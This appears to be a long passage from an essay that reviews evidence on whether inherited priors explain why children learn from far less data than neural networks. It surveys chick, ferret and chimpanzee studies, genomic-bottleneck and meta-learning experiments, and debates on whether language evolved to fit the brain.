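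The researchers tried larger networks, a form of short-term memory, and a filter that imitates the retina by emphasizing movement, but none of these solved the problem. Neither did training agents for 10 million time steps instead of the standard 1 million. A chick, by comparison, receives roughly 2 million images in five days. Agents also failed with pretrained visual networks, including Segment Anything, which is designed to separate objects from their surroundings. Parts of these networks did separate the object from the background, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had the right features but didn't discover which ones to use.

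This looks more like a missing inductive bias than a shortage of data. The bias could be simple, such as a tendency to become attached to whatever moves separately from its surroundings. The reward may also be part of the problem, because walking toward the background made the object look larger too, so the agents never had to tell them apart. Real chicks may have inherited a better reward signal than the one the researchers wrote, which would fit Patel's idea that evolution's main discoveries were loss functions. But the study covers only a few learning methods, and a newer one might succeed.

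A chick's ability to learn quickly also depends on the surroundings it grows up in. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognized objects with ordinary surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. Chicks also need to see objects move slowly and smoothly to learn to recognize them properly.

### An expectation that experience did not change

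Another experiment tested whether chicks have innate object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when something hides it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks in a virtual room where nothing ever hid anything. Then two screens rose from the floor, and an object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the next minute. In a harder test, a screen moved in front of the object and then returned to its place with the object hidden behind it. Seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen.

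The researchers then tried to teach chicks the opposite. Four chicks grew up seeing an object go behind one of two screens and come out from behind the same one. For another four, the object always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. Both worlds were equally predictable. The second group saw thousands of teleportations and no normal events. In the test, all eight chicks still waited by the screen the object had gone behind.

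In the harder test of the first experiment, the chicks last saw the object in the middle of the room but still went to the correct side, so they were not just going to the place where they last saw it. That rule could explain the second result without object permanence. The harder test makes it more likely that the chicks had an expectation about the hidden object, although a habit of following the screen that covered it could produce the same behavior.

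On either explanation, the chicks had a strong bias that thousands of examples failed to change. This bias saves them from having to learn how hidden objects behave in the natural world, but in the unnatural one it prevented them from learning a perfectly regular pattern that a flexible network could presumably have learned. Experience still has some effect, because chicks that grow up with objects that visibly jump from place to place have impaired object permanence.

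### Training before the eyes open

Wood and colleagues suggest that a chick may get this bias from activity in its retina. Long before the eyes open, cells in the retina start firing spontaneously, and the activity spreads in waves. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, as an object would.

The waves can shape the brain because of a learning rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Roughly, a synapse gets stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell. A brain cell may begin with connections from many parts of the retina. When a wave passes, neighboring retinal cells fire almost together, and their combined signals make the brain cell fire. Their synapses get stronger, while connections from distant parts of the retina, which fire at other times, weaken. The brain cell ends up responding to one small area of the retina. Arcaro and Livingstone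 describe a similar process in the cortex, where chemical gradients set up a rough map of the visual field and activity such as retinal waves refines it.

In simulations that Wood and colleagues cite, networks that combined such waves with this learning rule developed biases that helped with visual tasks. Nobody has shown that waves give chicks object permanence. It is also a hypothesis that the bias resists change because of the end of a critical period, a stage when the brain is especially easy to shape.

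Retinal waves make it hard to draw a line between innate and learned. They change synapses through neural activity, as learning does, but the activity doesn't come from the outside world. An engineer might call it pretraining on synthetic data. Any information the waves carry about real objects must already be present in the machinery that generates them, which evolved. The changes they make to synapses therefore count as part of what a child inherits, not as part of the child's own data.

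In this way even a small genome could supply something like trained weights. Evolution would then have designed both the learner and its first round of training, so the views of evolution as a designer and as pretraining could both be partly right.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

If activity can organize the visual cortex, the same learning machinery might also organize other parts of the cortex for vision. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this in newborn ferrets. They removed the usual targets of the eye's nerve fibers and cut the connection from the ear to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. The eye's fibers then grew into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex received visual signals.

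When the ferrets grew up, many cells in their auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles. Neighboring cells tended to respond to similar angles, as they do in the visual cortex. The researchers also trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to go to one side when they heard a sound and to the other when they saw a light. Then they showed a light where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, and the ferrets went to the side they had learned for light.

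These experiments are strong evidence that much of the cortex can use the same methods to learn different things. They count against the idea that the genome contains a separate, detailed wiring plan for every kind of input. But the rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. Arcaro and Livingstone also note that auditory cortex still processes rerouted visual input according to its own inherent organization. Auditory and visual cortex could share an inherited general-purpose circuit, which Zador's genomic bottleneck would favor. The researchers did not measure how much visual experience the rewired cortex needed, so the experiments show that it is flexible but not that it learns quickly.

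### Chimpanzees in human homes

The ferret experiments kept the genome the same and changed the input. Several families did the reverse by raising a chimpanzee like a human child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee of seven and a half months, and raised her alongside their 10-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they tried to treat the two alike. Gua was ahead of Donald in several physical skills and at first responded to more spoken requests. But she never said a word, and Donald began to imitate her food calls.

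Keith and Catherine Hayes made a longer attempt with Viki, whom they adopted soon after her birth in 1947. They taught her to speak by moving her lips with their hands. After years of training, she could say about four rough words, including "mama," "papa" and "cup."

The failures of Gua and Viki are weak evidence about their ability to learn language if chimpanzees have the wrong mouth and throat for speech. Anatomy may not be the main obstacle, since a 2016 study by Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues found that a macaque's vocal tract could produce enough different vowels for intelligible speech. But an ape also needs fine control over the muscles of its mouth and throat, and a lack of control would hide what it knows just as much as the wrong anatomy would.

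Sign language avoids the problem. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim, who spent his early life with a family in New York. Nim learned about 125 signs in less than four years and produced thousands of combinations. At first Terrace thought some followed grammatical rules, but when he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim often repeated what his teachers had just signed. Nim's combinations also stayed short on average, whereas the sentences of hearing and deaf children grow longer as they learn. His longer combinations mostly repeated the same few signs.

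Critics replied that Nim had not been raised much like a child. He had dozens of teachers, who came and went, and many of his lessons took place in a small, bare room. Frequent drilling could have encouraged him to imitate. A better upbringing seems to help. The bonobo Kanzi began to learn symbols as an infant by watching researchers teach his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues later gave him 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, and he carried out 72 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. Unlike Kanzi, the girl went on to acquire full language.

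Few apes have been raised in human homes, and none had exactly a child's experience, but the difference in outcome is so large that the human genome almost certainly supplies something that matters for language. That could be an innate grammar, a stronger urge to communicate, better control of the voice, or an ability to learn from longer sequences. It could also be brain size, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If a small network and a large one trained on the same text and only the large one became fluent, nobody would infer that the large one had started with a grammar. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that a child's genes affect how much the child learns from the words it hears, but it can't show whether those genes supply knowledge, a better way of learning, or just a larger brain.

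## Can an inherited prior make an artificial network learn faster?

A chimpanzee and a child differ across their whole genomes, so raising them alike can't show which part of the child's inheritance matters for language. With artificial networks, researchers can choose what a network inherits, keep everything else the same, and measure how much training it needs.

### Learning that guides evolution

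Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan described an early simulation of this kind in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated animal's brain has 20 possible connections, which can be on or off. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings is useful. A brain with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right, so natural selection cannot reach the useful setting through gradual improvements.

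Every connection has a gene with three versions, which switch the connection on, switch it off, or leave it open. At first, about half of the genes are open, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. During its life, an animal tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and stops if it finds the useful one. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it has, up to 20 times as many as an animal that never succeeds. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned.

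An animal with 10 right genes and 10 open ones has only 1,024 possible combinations to try, so it has a 62 percent chance of finding the useful one. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. In the first generation only about 3 animals in 1,000 have no wrong genes, but those that succeed have so many offspring that wrong genes soon become rare. Right genes then gradually replace open ones. Without learning, selection could not favor any animal over another until one happened to inherit all 20 right genes. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

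Each time a correct gene replaces an open one, the number of settings an animal has to search halves. With 10 open connections it needs about 1,000 tries on average, and with 5 it needs about 32. The animals learn by blind guessing throughout, so inheritance alone can make a learner need far less data, as the objection from evolution requires.

The simulation also suggests why evolution might leave much to learning. An animal with five open connections finds the answer so quickly that it has only about 3 percent fewer offspring than one born with the answer. Selection against the last open genes is therefore weak.

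But the useful setting is the same in every generation and fits in 20 bits. A child has to learn a language its distant ancestors never heard, so its genes can't store the answer this way. The simulation doesn't show whether evolution can also help with problems that are new to each generation.

### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through a genomic bottleneck. In their experiments, a small network represents the genome and a large one represents the brain. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, which stands for the molecules on the surface of a nerve cell. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the link between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole large network.

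The two networks train in turns:

1. The large network trains briefly on its task.
2. The small network trains to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. The weights it produces, which are only roughly the same, become the large network's starting weights for the next round.

After 500 rounds, the researchers tested a newly generated large network before it had any training of its own. The first task was to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The large network had 636,010 parameters, 322 times as many as the 1,973 in its "genome". It classified 94 percent of new digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for a network with random weights and 98 percent for a fully trained one. When the genome had 1,038 times fewer parameters than the large network, accuracy was still 79 percent.

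CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of airplanes, cats, cars and other things, was harder. The large network here was convolutional, with nine layers and about 1.4 million weights. After a 92-fold compression, it scored 76 percent before training, compared with 89 percent for the fully trained version. The method also worked for BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well from the first episodes as a trained one.

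A compact set of wiring rules can therefore encode a lot of skill. The compression is still modest compared with the human case, where a full list of the brain's synapses would be more than 5 million times too large for the constrained part of the genome. The experiment's second step also updates the genome directly with what the large network learned in its "lifetime", whereas animals don't pass on what they learn. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that natural selection could reach a similar result more slowly through the Baldwin effect.

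### A head start and faster learning

The most important result for sample efficiency came when Shuvaev and colleagues trained the generated networks further. On CIFAR-10, a network with inherited weights started at a higher level but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level by training. When the researchers shifted its learning curve horizontally, it matched the ordinary network's curve.

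Inheritance had given the network a head start without making it a faster learner. Suppose an ordinary network reaches a skill of A(n) after n examples. A network with a head start worth n₀ examples reaches

A(n + n₀),

while a network that learns k times faster reaches

A(kn).

Suppose a head start is worth n₀ = 10,000 examples, and faster learning divides the number of examples needed by k = 5. If an ordinary network needs 12,500 examples to reach some level, a network with either advantage needs 2,500. If the ordinary network needs a million, the head start reduces this only to 990,000, while faster learning reduces it to 200,000. A head start saves a fixed amount of data, so it matters less as the task gets longer. For a head start to explain why a child needs only 100 million words, it would have to be worth all the additional words a network needs.

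The experiment does not rule out that inheritance can speed up learning, because the small network was trained to reproduce good performance at birth. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that better performance at birth and faster learning are separate goals, and that evolution probably favored both.

Shuvaev and colleagues also tried the inherited weights on tasks the "genome" had not been prepared for. A network that inherited weights for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspect that digits were too simple a task to force the network to find features useful for other tasks.

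The transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went much better. An ordinary network needed about 20 epochs (passes through the training data), while a network that inherited compressed weights in all nine layers needed about one. Copying the full set of trained weights gave the same result, so compressing them into 92 times fewer numbers had lost nothing that helped. When the network inherited only the first layer or the first two, the compressed weights did better than the copied ones. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 epochs using compressed weights, compared with 4.8 using copied ones. Inheriting only the last two layers slowed learning.

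Early layers of an image network tend to detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for almost any picture, while the last layers are specific to the categories. The house-number results therefore support Zador's idea that a bottleneck favors general rules. An experiment with a simulated cheetah also supports it. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks compressed 4.9-fold ran normally. When the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts, much sooner than networks that started with the full trained weights.

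As a control, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, which destroyed the wiring but kept the same mixture of large and small values. The shuffled network did no better than chance at first, but it then learned markedly faster than a network with the usual random weights. So part of the benefit of inherited weights can come from having values of a suitable size, which a few numbers can specify without containing any knowledge of the task.

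### Generated links between modules

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to recurrent networks, which can hold a memory because their units feed signals back to one another. The networks receive a stream of ones and zeros. In the harder of two tasks, they have to determine whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones.

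The network grows as the task gets harder. A first module, with between 20 and 80 units, learns the task for n = 2, and the network adds a copy of it for each further value of n. The connections inside the modules stay the same, but each module needs suitable links from the one before it. Gradient descent adjusts these links directly in one version of the network, while in the other it adjusts a small network that generates them.

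With 80 units per module, each set of links has 6,400 weights, so a network that handles every n up to 40 has about 243,000 weights. The small generating network's parameter count hardly grows as the large network adds modules, and the links it generates are much more regular. If the modules have fewer than 60 units, networks with generated links also tolerate random noise added to their weights better.

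Hamidi and colleagues report an improvement in "learning efficiency", which they define as the highest n a network can handle divided by the number of parameters that training has to adjust. This doesn't measure how many examples the network needs. Some of the generating networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random initial weights. The study strengthens the case that short rules can build large working networks, but it gives no evidence that such networks need less data.

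### Evolving the starting weights

Researchers at Princeton avoided the problem of passing learned weights back into the genome in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint that the journal *eLife* published with critical reviews in 2026. They briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent, and the networks that performed best after training became parents. The offspring inherited their parents' starting weights with small random changes, but nothing their parents had learned. Selection therefore favored starting weights that led to good performance after training.

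In the main task, the networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks were no better at the task before training than the first generation. But they mastered it in 148 epochs of training, compared with 1,597 for networks without this evolution. The evolved networks inherited no head start, so this result is the reverse of what Shuvaev and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

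One reviewer considered the mechanism implausible as a model of evolution because every offspring inherits a full set of weights, which a genome is too small to hold. The same reviewer asked for a control in which a network trains a little, receives some random noise, and trains again, because without it nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from selection. Reviewers also objected that the networks evolved on the same single task that the researchers later used to test them, whereas evolution would have to prepare an animal for many tasks.

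The other reviewer pointed out that researchers had published nearly the same algorithm before, and that Hinton and Nowlan's animals already passed on unlearned starting points. The reviewer also suggested that the evolved networks may have learned quickly because evolution had pushed their internal representations of all the items far apart, so training only had to attach the right facts to each one. If so, the networks had an easier problem to solve, which is what a good inductive bias should provide. But they would also have lost the similarities between items, such as those among birds, that let a learner guess facts it hasn't seen.

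It is also difficult to treat this as a tenfold gain in sample efficiency, because each epoch goes through the same facts. A network that needs 148 epochs does less computing than one that needs 1,597, but both see exactly the same data. The same caution applies to the 20-fold gain on house numbers. A child's advantage is that it learns from fewer words, so experiments that count new examples are better evidence.

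### Practice on 25,000 invented languages

McCoy and Griffiths did count examples, and they prepared their networks with many different problems instead of one. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, if the rule is to repeat AB one or more times, ABABAB belongs to the language and ABBA does not.

A symbolic program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi could already learn many such languages from 10 or fewer examples. It applies Bayes' rule with a prior that favors languages with short definitions. But it can take as long as a week to learn a single language, and a collection of real English is far too large for it. McCoy and Griffiths wanted a network with a similar prior that could also handle English. They wrote down a probability distribution that favors simple formal languages and transferred it to a network through meta-learning:

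1. They drew a language at random from the distribution.
2. They copied the network and trained the copy on some strings from that language.
3. They tested the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

They repeated this for 25,000 languages. The network was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. This process changed only the network's starting weights, and the network still learned each language by ordinary gradient descent.

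The researchers then tested the network on 56 languages it had never seen. It nearly closed the tenfold gap between ordinary networks and the symbolic learner in the number of examples needed, and it took at most two and a half minutes per language. Ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages worked much less well. These results are better evidence of faster learning than the image experiments, because the languages were new and the researchers measured the reduction in examples needed.

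The next test used 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, close to the estimated 10 million that a child hears in the first two to five years. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when it predicts the next one. The ordinary network had a perplexity of 19.75 and the meta-trained one 19.67. With half of the words, the figures were 23.4 and 22.7.

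Doubling the number of words lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. At that rate, the inherited prior helped about as much as 13 percent more words when the network had half of the collection, and about 2 percent more when it had all of it. These percentages are rough interpolations, and smaller networks gained more in some cases. The prior's tenfold gain on formal languages had almost disappeared in English.

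*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the work, says that the simulations don't support the conclusion that language models can learn English rapidly with such a prior. The perplexity figures support this criticism, but perplexity may be an unfair test of a prior about grammar. The formal languages had at most 10 symbols and the English collection had 17,096 different words, so McCoy and Griffiths had to replace the layers that represent individual words with random ones. On Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, nearly everything an adult knows about a language concerns its words, so a network could inherit perfect knowledge of grammar and still have almost all of the language to learn.

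The prior did have clearer effects where it was most relevant. The formal languages contained a lot of repetition and nesting, and the meta-trained network was better at English sentences with several levels of nesting, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Its advantage was small on four broad tests of grammar, and on one of them it disappeared when the researchers left out the sentences with nesting.

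The prior came from 25,000 languages, all generated by a 21-kilobyte program. A file of that size would take up only about 0.03 percent of the human genome's constrained DNA. The network's two recurrent layers have about 17 million weights, but a genome wouldn't have to store these directly. It could store instructions for generating practice material on which the developing brain trains itself, as may happen with the waves in a chick's retina. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that anything like this happens for language. They use meta-learning only to give a network a particular bias.

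### What the networks had acquired

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) doubted that such a network acquires a preference for simplicity. They prepared some networks with mostly simple languages and others with mostly complex ones, all from the same collection of 5,000. If the networks were acquiring a prior, those prepared with complex languages should have done worse, but both groups improved by about the same amount.

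They then prepared networks with a single language each. One of these languages has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order, such as aabbcc. A network has to count to get the b's and c's right. Preparation with one such language helped as much as preparation with all 5,000. Languages that can be learned without counting or any similar memory, such as plain repetition, hardly helped. Preparation also didn't help GRUs, a type of network that resembles the LSTM but can't count in the same way.

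Goodale and colleagues conclude that the networks had acquired a mechanism, such as a counter, that later training could use. They inferred this from the networks' behavior and didn't look inside them for a counter, but it explains why one language can be enough and why GRUs did not benefit. The result is encouraging for the debate about evolution, because a genome can more easily encode a few useful circuits than detailed expectations about language. It also shows that starting weights can't make up for an architecture that lacks the necessary machinery.

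*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths merely gave the network a favorable starting point, whereas a real prior would keep influencing the learner throughout training and stop it from fitting accidental patterns in its data. McCoy and Griffiths trained their network for only 6 to 15 epochs on each new language when it had 10 or 100 examples. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network's predictions for new strings often got worse.

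Well and colleagues also criticize how McCoy and Griffiths scored the networks, because the score considered only the 25 most common strings of each language. These are mostly short, and many of them appear in the training data. As a harder test, they used the language of a's followed by an equal number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the meta-trained network ended strings correctly up to 38 a's but failed on longer ones. With 100,000 training strings, it ended them correctly only up to 45 a's. The symbolic learner had found the rule, so it was right for strings of any length.

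Well and colleagues are right that a starting point is not a prior in the strict sense. It is still an inductive bias, because it affects which explanations a network reaches in limited training. The network also generalized well beyond the 16 a's it had seen. People rarely use sentences with more than a few levels of nesting, so a failure at 39 is weak evidence about how well the method could model a child. The criticism of the scoring is more damaging. The tenfold gain holds for common strings and short training, and may not extend to mastery of the underlying rule.

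### Artificial patterns before text

McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well with transformers, the type of network used in large language models. A simpler approach is to train a transformer first on artificial patterns and then on ordinary text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), by Michael Hu and colleagues, calls this "pre-pretraining". The best patterns were formal languages with nested structure, like brackets inside brackets. For a model with a billion parameters and about 1.6 billion tokens of text, pre-pretraining achieved the same prediction error as ordinary training with a third fewer tokens in total. The artificial strings also reduced the error more than the same amount of additional text did.

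Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a local rule. The patterns have nothing to do with language, but the models later reached a given level of performance on text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. If every training step uses fresh text, they needed 29 to 38 percent less text.

These gains are small, but they occur in ordinary text and in the type of network that matters most for current AI. The patterns come from short rules that would easily fit in a genome, though nobody has found an inherited source of such patterns that prepares the brain for grammar. The gains may come partly from better-scaled weights, as in the shuffled network of Shuvaev and colleagues. Without a control for that, it's hard to tell how much a network has learned from the patterns.

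### Recordings from one child

Other researchers have instead given networks a child's experience with very little of a child's inheritance. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on its head over two years. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects, people or space beyond what their general-purpose architectures provide. On a range of visual tests, the best ones reached on average about 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. They could distinguish broad categories and roughly locate objects, but were worse at picking out objects than networks trained on all of ImageNet.

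Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) added speech in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of recordings from a child between 6 and 25 months of age, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. The network learned to match video frames with the speech heard at that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it then picked the right picture 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It also recognized some of the objects in pictures unlike any in the recordings, though less reliably.

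These studies show that a learner doesn't need innate categories to begin connecting words with things, but they are far from showing that a learner without them could learn like a child. The test covered only 22 words, while a child of 25 months typically knows hundreds and can combine them into short sentences. The network's task was also easier in some ways, because people had transcribed the speech and the network could go over the same recordings many times. But by that age a child has had about 100 times as much experience as the recordings contain.

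The recordings also reflect the child's inheritance. The child decided where to turn its head, what to pick up and whom to approach, and its parents responded by naming things. If evolution gives infants an interest in faces or moving objects, it has already improved the network's training data. A network that steered a camera around the same house without any such built-in preferences might collect much less useful video.

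### The gains and the gap

The measured gains are easiest to compare when sorted by what they count.

| Experiment | Reduction in training | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shuvaev and colleagues, house numbers | about 20 times | Passes through the same images |
| *Evolution imposes an inductive bias*, facts about plants and animals | about 11 times | Passes through the same facts |
| McCoy and Griffiths, formal languages | about 10 times | Examples |
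| McCoy and Griffiths, speech to children | 1.02 to 1.13 times | Words (interpolated) |
| *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, text | 1.5 times | Tokens |
| Lee and colleagues, text | 1.4 to 1.6 times | Training steps |

The large reductions come from repeated passes through the same data or from tiny artificial languages. On real language, no gain in the table exceeds a factor of 1.6. According to Goodale and colleagues, a modern language model receives five to six orders of magnitude more data than a child, which agrees with the ratio of 300,000 calculated earlier. A gain of 1.5 reduces that ratio to 200,000.

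That comparison is too harsh, since large models learn far more than a child does. Nobody knows how much text a current network would need to match only a 12-year-old's command of language. Suppose it were 10 billion words, or 100 times what the child hears. A 1.5-fold gain would still leave the network needing 67 times as much as the child, and it would take more than 11 independent gains of that size to close the whole gap. The gains are unlikely to be independent, because training on brackets and on cellular automata may well build some of the same circuits.

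The prior's effect also shrank as McCoy and Griffiths' network was trained on more English. If that pattern holds, a similar inherited prior would help children most in their first years and least with the later part of their 100 million words. *A promise of LLMs* takes the continuing gap between BabyLM models and people as a sign that current architectures cannot learn the right generalizations from a plausible amount of text. That is possible, but the gap could also remain because nobody has yet found the right starting weights.

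Researchers have tried only a few kinds of inheritance, mostly on small networks, so the experiments can't rule out a much better one. No one has tested a network under all the conditions that a child's inheritance has to meet. Shuvaev and colleagues limited the size of what a network inherits but prepared it with one task at a time, while McCoy and Griffiths used thousands of languages and placed no such limit, so their network inherited every weight. A closer test would prepare a network for many different worlds, limit the size of what it inherits, and then count how many new examples it needs in a new world.

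## Do people learn quickly where evolution could not have prepared them?

Children could still need so little data because evolution gave them a much better inheritance than researchers have given any network. One way to check is to look at skills too new for natural selection to have affected, such as computer programming, which is only about 80 years, or three generations, old. If people learn quickly because their genes contain knowledge about particular subjects, their advantage over networks should be large for vision and movement and shrink for programming. If it doesn't shrink, it probably comes from something more general, such as a better way of learning.

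This test can only distinguish inherited knowledge about a subject from an inherited ability to learn about any subject. It can't show that evolution is irrelevant, because the brain's way of learning evolved too.

### Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming

Ilya Sutskever used this test in the November 2025 interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks evolution could well explain why people see, hear and move so well. Our ancestors had to move around for hundreds of millions of years, so we may have inherited a very strong prior for movement. A robot can become dexterous after huge amounts of practice in simulation, but he thinks training one in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does is far out of reach. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, has pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive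 in about 10 hours, but Sutskever replies that the teenager's vision is already excellent. He remembers that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life by then in his parents' house.

Mathematics and programming don't fit this explanation. People learn them reliably too, though almost none of our ancestors needed them. Sutskever concludes that people learn well mainly because of some fundamental principle, and less because of a complicated prior. He includes language in the argument but relies more on mathematics and programming. He has ideas about the principle, but told Patel that he could not discuss them freely.

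The memory about cars is weak evidence for evolution's role in learning. Cars are too recent for anyone to have inherited a car detector, and a child who sees 10 images a second for 12 hours a day receives almost 800 million images in five years, though Sutskever points out that they lack variety.

The argument from mathematics is better, but nobody has measured how large the human advantage is in that subject. A student who spends an hour a day on mathematics for 180 days a year over 11 years has spent about 2,000 hours on it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, the student would take in about 4 million words of mathematics. Patel said in the interview that present models are already better than the average person at mathematics, programming and language. To apply the test properly, someone would have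 to measure how much text a network needs to become only as good as an ordinary student, and then check whether the ratio of that amount to the student's is smaller than the ratio for vision.

A brain could also have inherited something simple that helps with new subjects. Sutskever's example is emotions, which he thinks let people judge their own progress. Teenage drivers can tell at once that they are driving badly, without a teacher to grade them. These emotions evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors, and he thinks they still work in the modern world because they are fairly simple. He says hunger may be an exception, since it guides people badly where food is abundant. If he is right, part of what helps a student learn to program evolved tens of millions of years ago. Fast learning in a new subject is therefore evidence against inherited knowledge of that subject, but it does not rule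 out an inherited prior that is useful almost everywhere.

### Language as a moving target

It is less clear whether language is old enough for evolution to have prepared children for it. *The language faculty that wasn't* contrasts language with vision. The visual world has stayed much the same over the tens of millions of years in which the primate visual system evolved, while language probably arose in the last 100,000 to 200,000 years. Individual languages also change quickly. The Indo-European family, which includes English, Russian and Hindi, diverged in less than 10,000 years.

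Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen argued in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* (2009) that language is therefore a "moving target". By the time a gene for some feature of grammar had spread, the feature would often have changed. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, explains the simulation behind this claim. A feature of the language has two possible forms, and learners guess until they hit the right one. A neutral learner guesses each form with probability 0.5, so it needs 2 tries on average. A specialist guesses its preferred form with probability 0.8. It needs

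1/0.8 = 1.25 tries if the language has that form, and 1/0.2 = 5 tries if it has the other.

The specialist needs 0.75 fewer tries than the neutral learner when the language has the specialist's preferred form and 3 more when it doesn't, so on average it learns faster only if the language has that form more than 80 percent of the time. A stronger specialist, which guesses its preferred form with probability 0.95, learns faster on average only if the language has that form more than 95 percent of the time. Faster learners have more offspring in the simulation, so specialists spread when the language is stable and neutral learners take over when it changes often.

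Chater and colleagues conclude that most of the biological basis of language existed before language did, and that languages evolved to fit the brain. This gives another explanation for why children learn languages so easily. Every language has been learned by many generations of children, and forms they found hard to learn tended to disappear. Smith describes experiments in which people learned made-up words for a set of objects and then tried to reproduce them. The next person learned from these attempts, often without the first person intending to teach. When participants only had to remember the words, the language lost most of its distinctions. When they also had to use the words to communicate, the words came to consist of reusable parts with their own meanings, much as in real languages.

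A child's first guesses about a language may then be right because earlier children had the same tendencies. Those tendencies might greatly reduce the data a child needs, even if none of them evolved for language. A network doesn't share the tendencies that the language has adapted to. The same applies to mathematical notation and programming languages, which people designed for other people.

Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom defended an innate grammar in 1990 by arguing that people can communicate only if they share the same rules, which would favor genes that build in many of those rules. Some features of language may also have been stable enough for genes to encode them. Christiansen, Reali and Chater accept this for features that are useful for communication or learning. In their later simulations, reported in *Biological Adaptations for Functional Features of Language* (2011), such features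 could become genetically fixed even while the rest of the language changed quickly. The moving-target argument therefore applies mainly to arbitrary rules of grammar.

De Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, questioned whether rapid change is such a serious obstacle, even for arbitrary features. They pointed out that specialists in the earlier simulation lose much more from a mismatch than they gain from a match. In their own model, the gain and the loss are equal. With 500 people and a language that changes about once every ten generations, a new specialist gene was about a third as likely to spread to everyone as it would have been if the language never changed. With 15,000 people and a change every two generations, its chances fell roughly tenfold. Specialists did better if a few of them could push the whole language toward their preferred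 form.

But their model has only two forms, so a language that changes will soon change back to a form that suits the specialists. A real grammar could change in many more ways and might not return for a very long time. The model therefore weakens the claim that genes could never adapt to arbitrary grammar, but it gives little reason to think they did.

Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita (2018), in *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, add that the speed of language change depends on the period over which it is measured. A language can change quickly back and forth over a few generations but show little overall change over thousands of years. In their simulations, biological evolution could not keep up with the language over short periods but could over long ones. They also cite a suggestion by Szabolcs Számadó and colleagues that languages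 may have changed much more slowly in the past.

The most plausible position is between the two extremes. *The interaction engine* lists adaptations that seem to be for language, including finer control of breathing and the voice, hearing tuned to speech, and brain pathways for imitating sounds, but it attributes most of the complexity of language to culture. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2012) points out that culture has much to explain, because languages vary widely even though their speakers are biologically very similar. Some languages use tones or clicks to distinguish words, and some have no clear difference between nouns and verbs.

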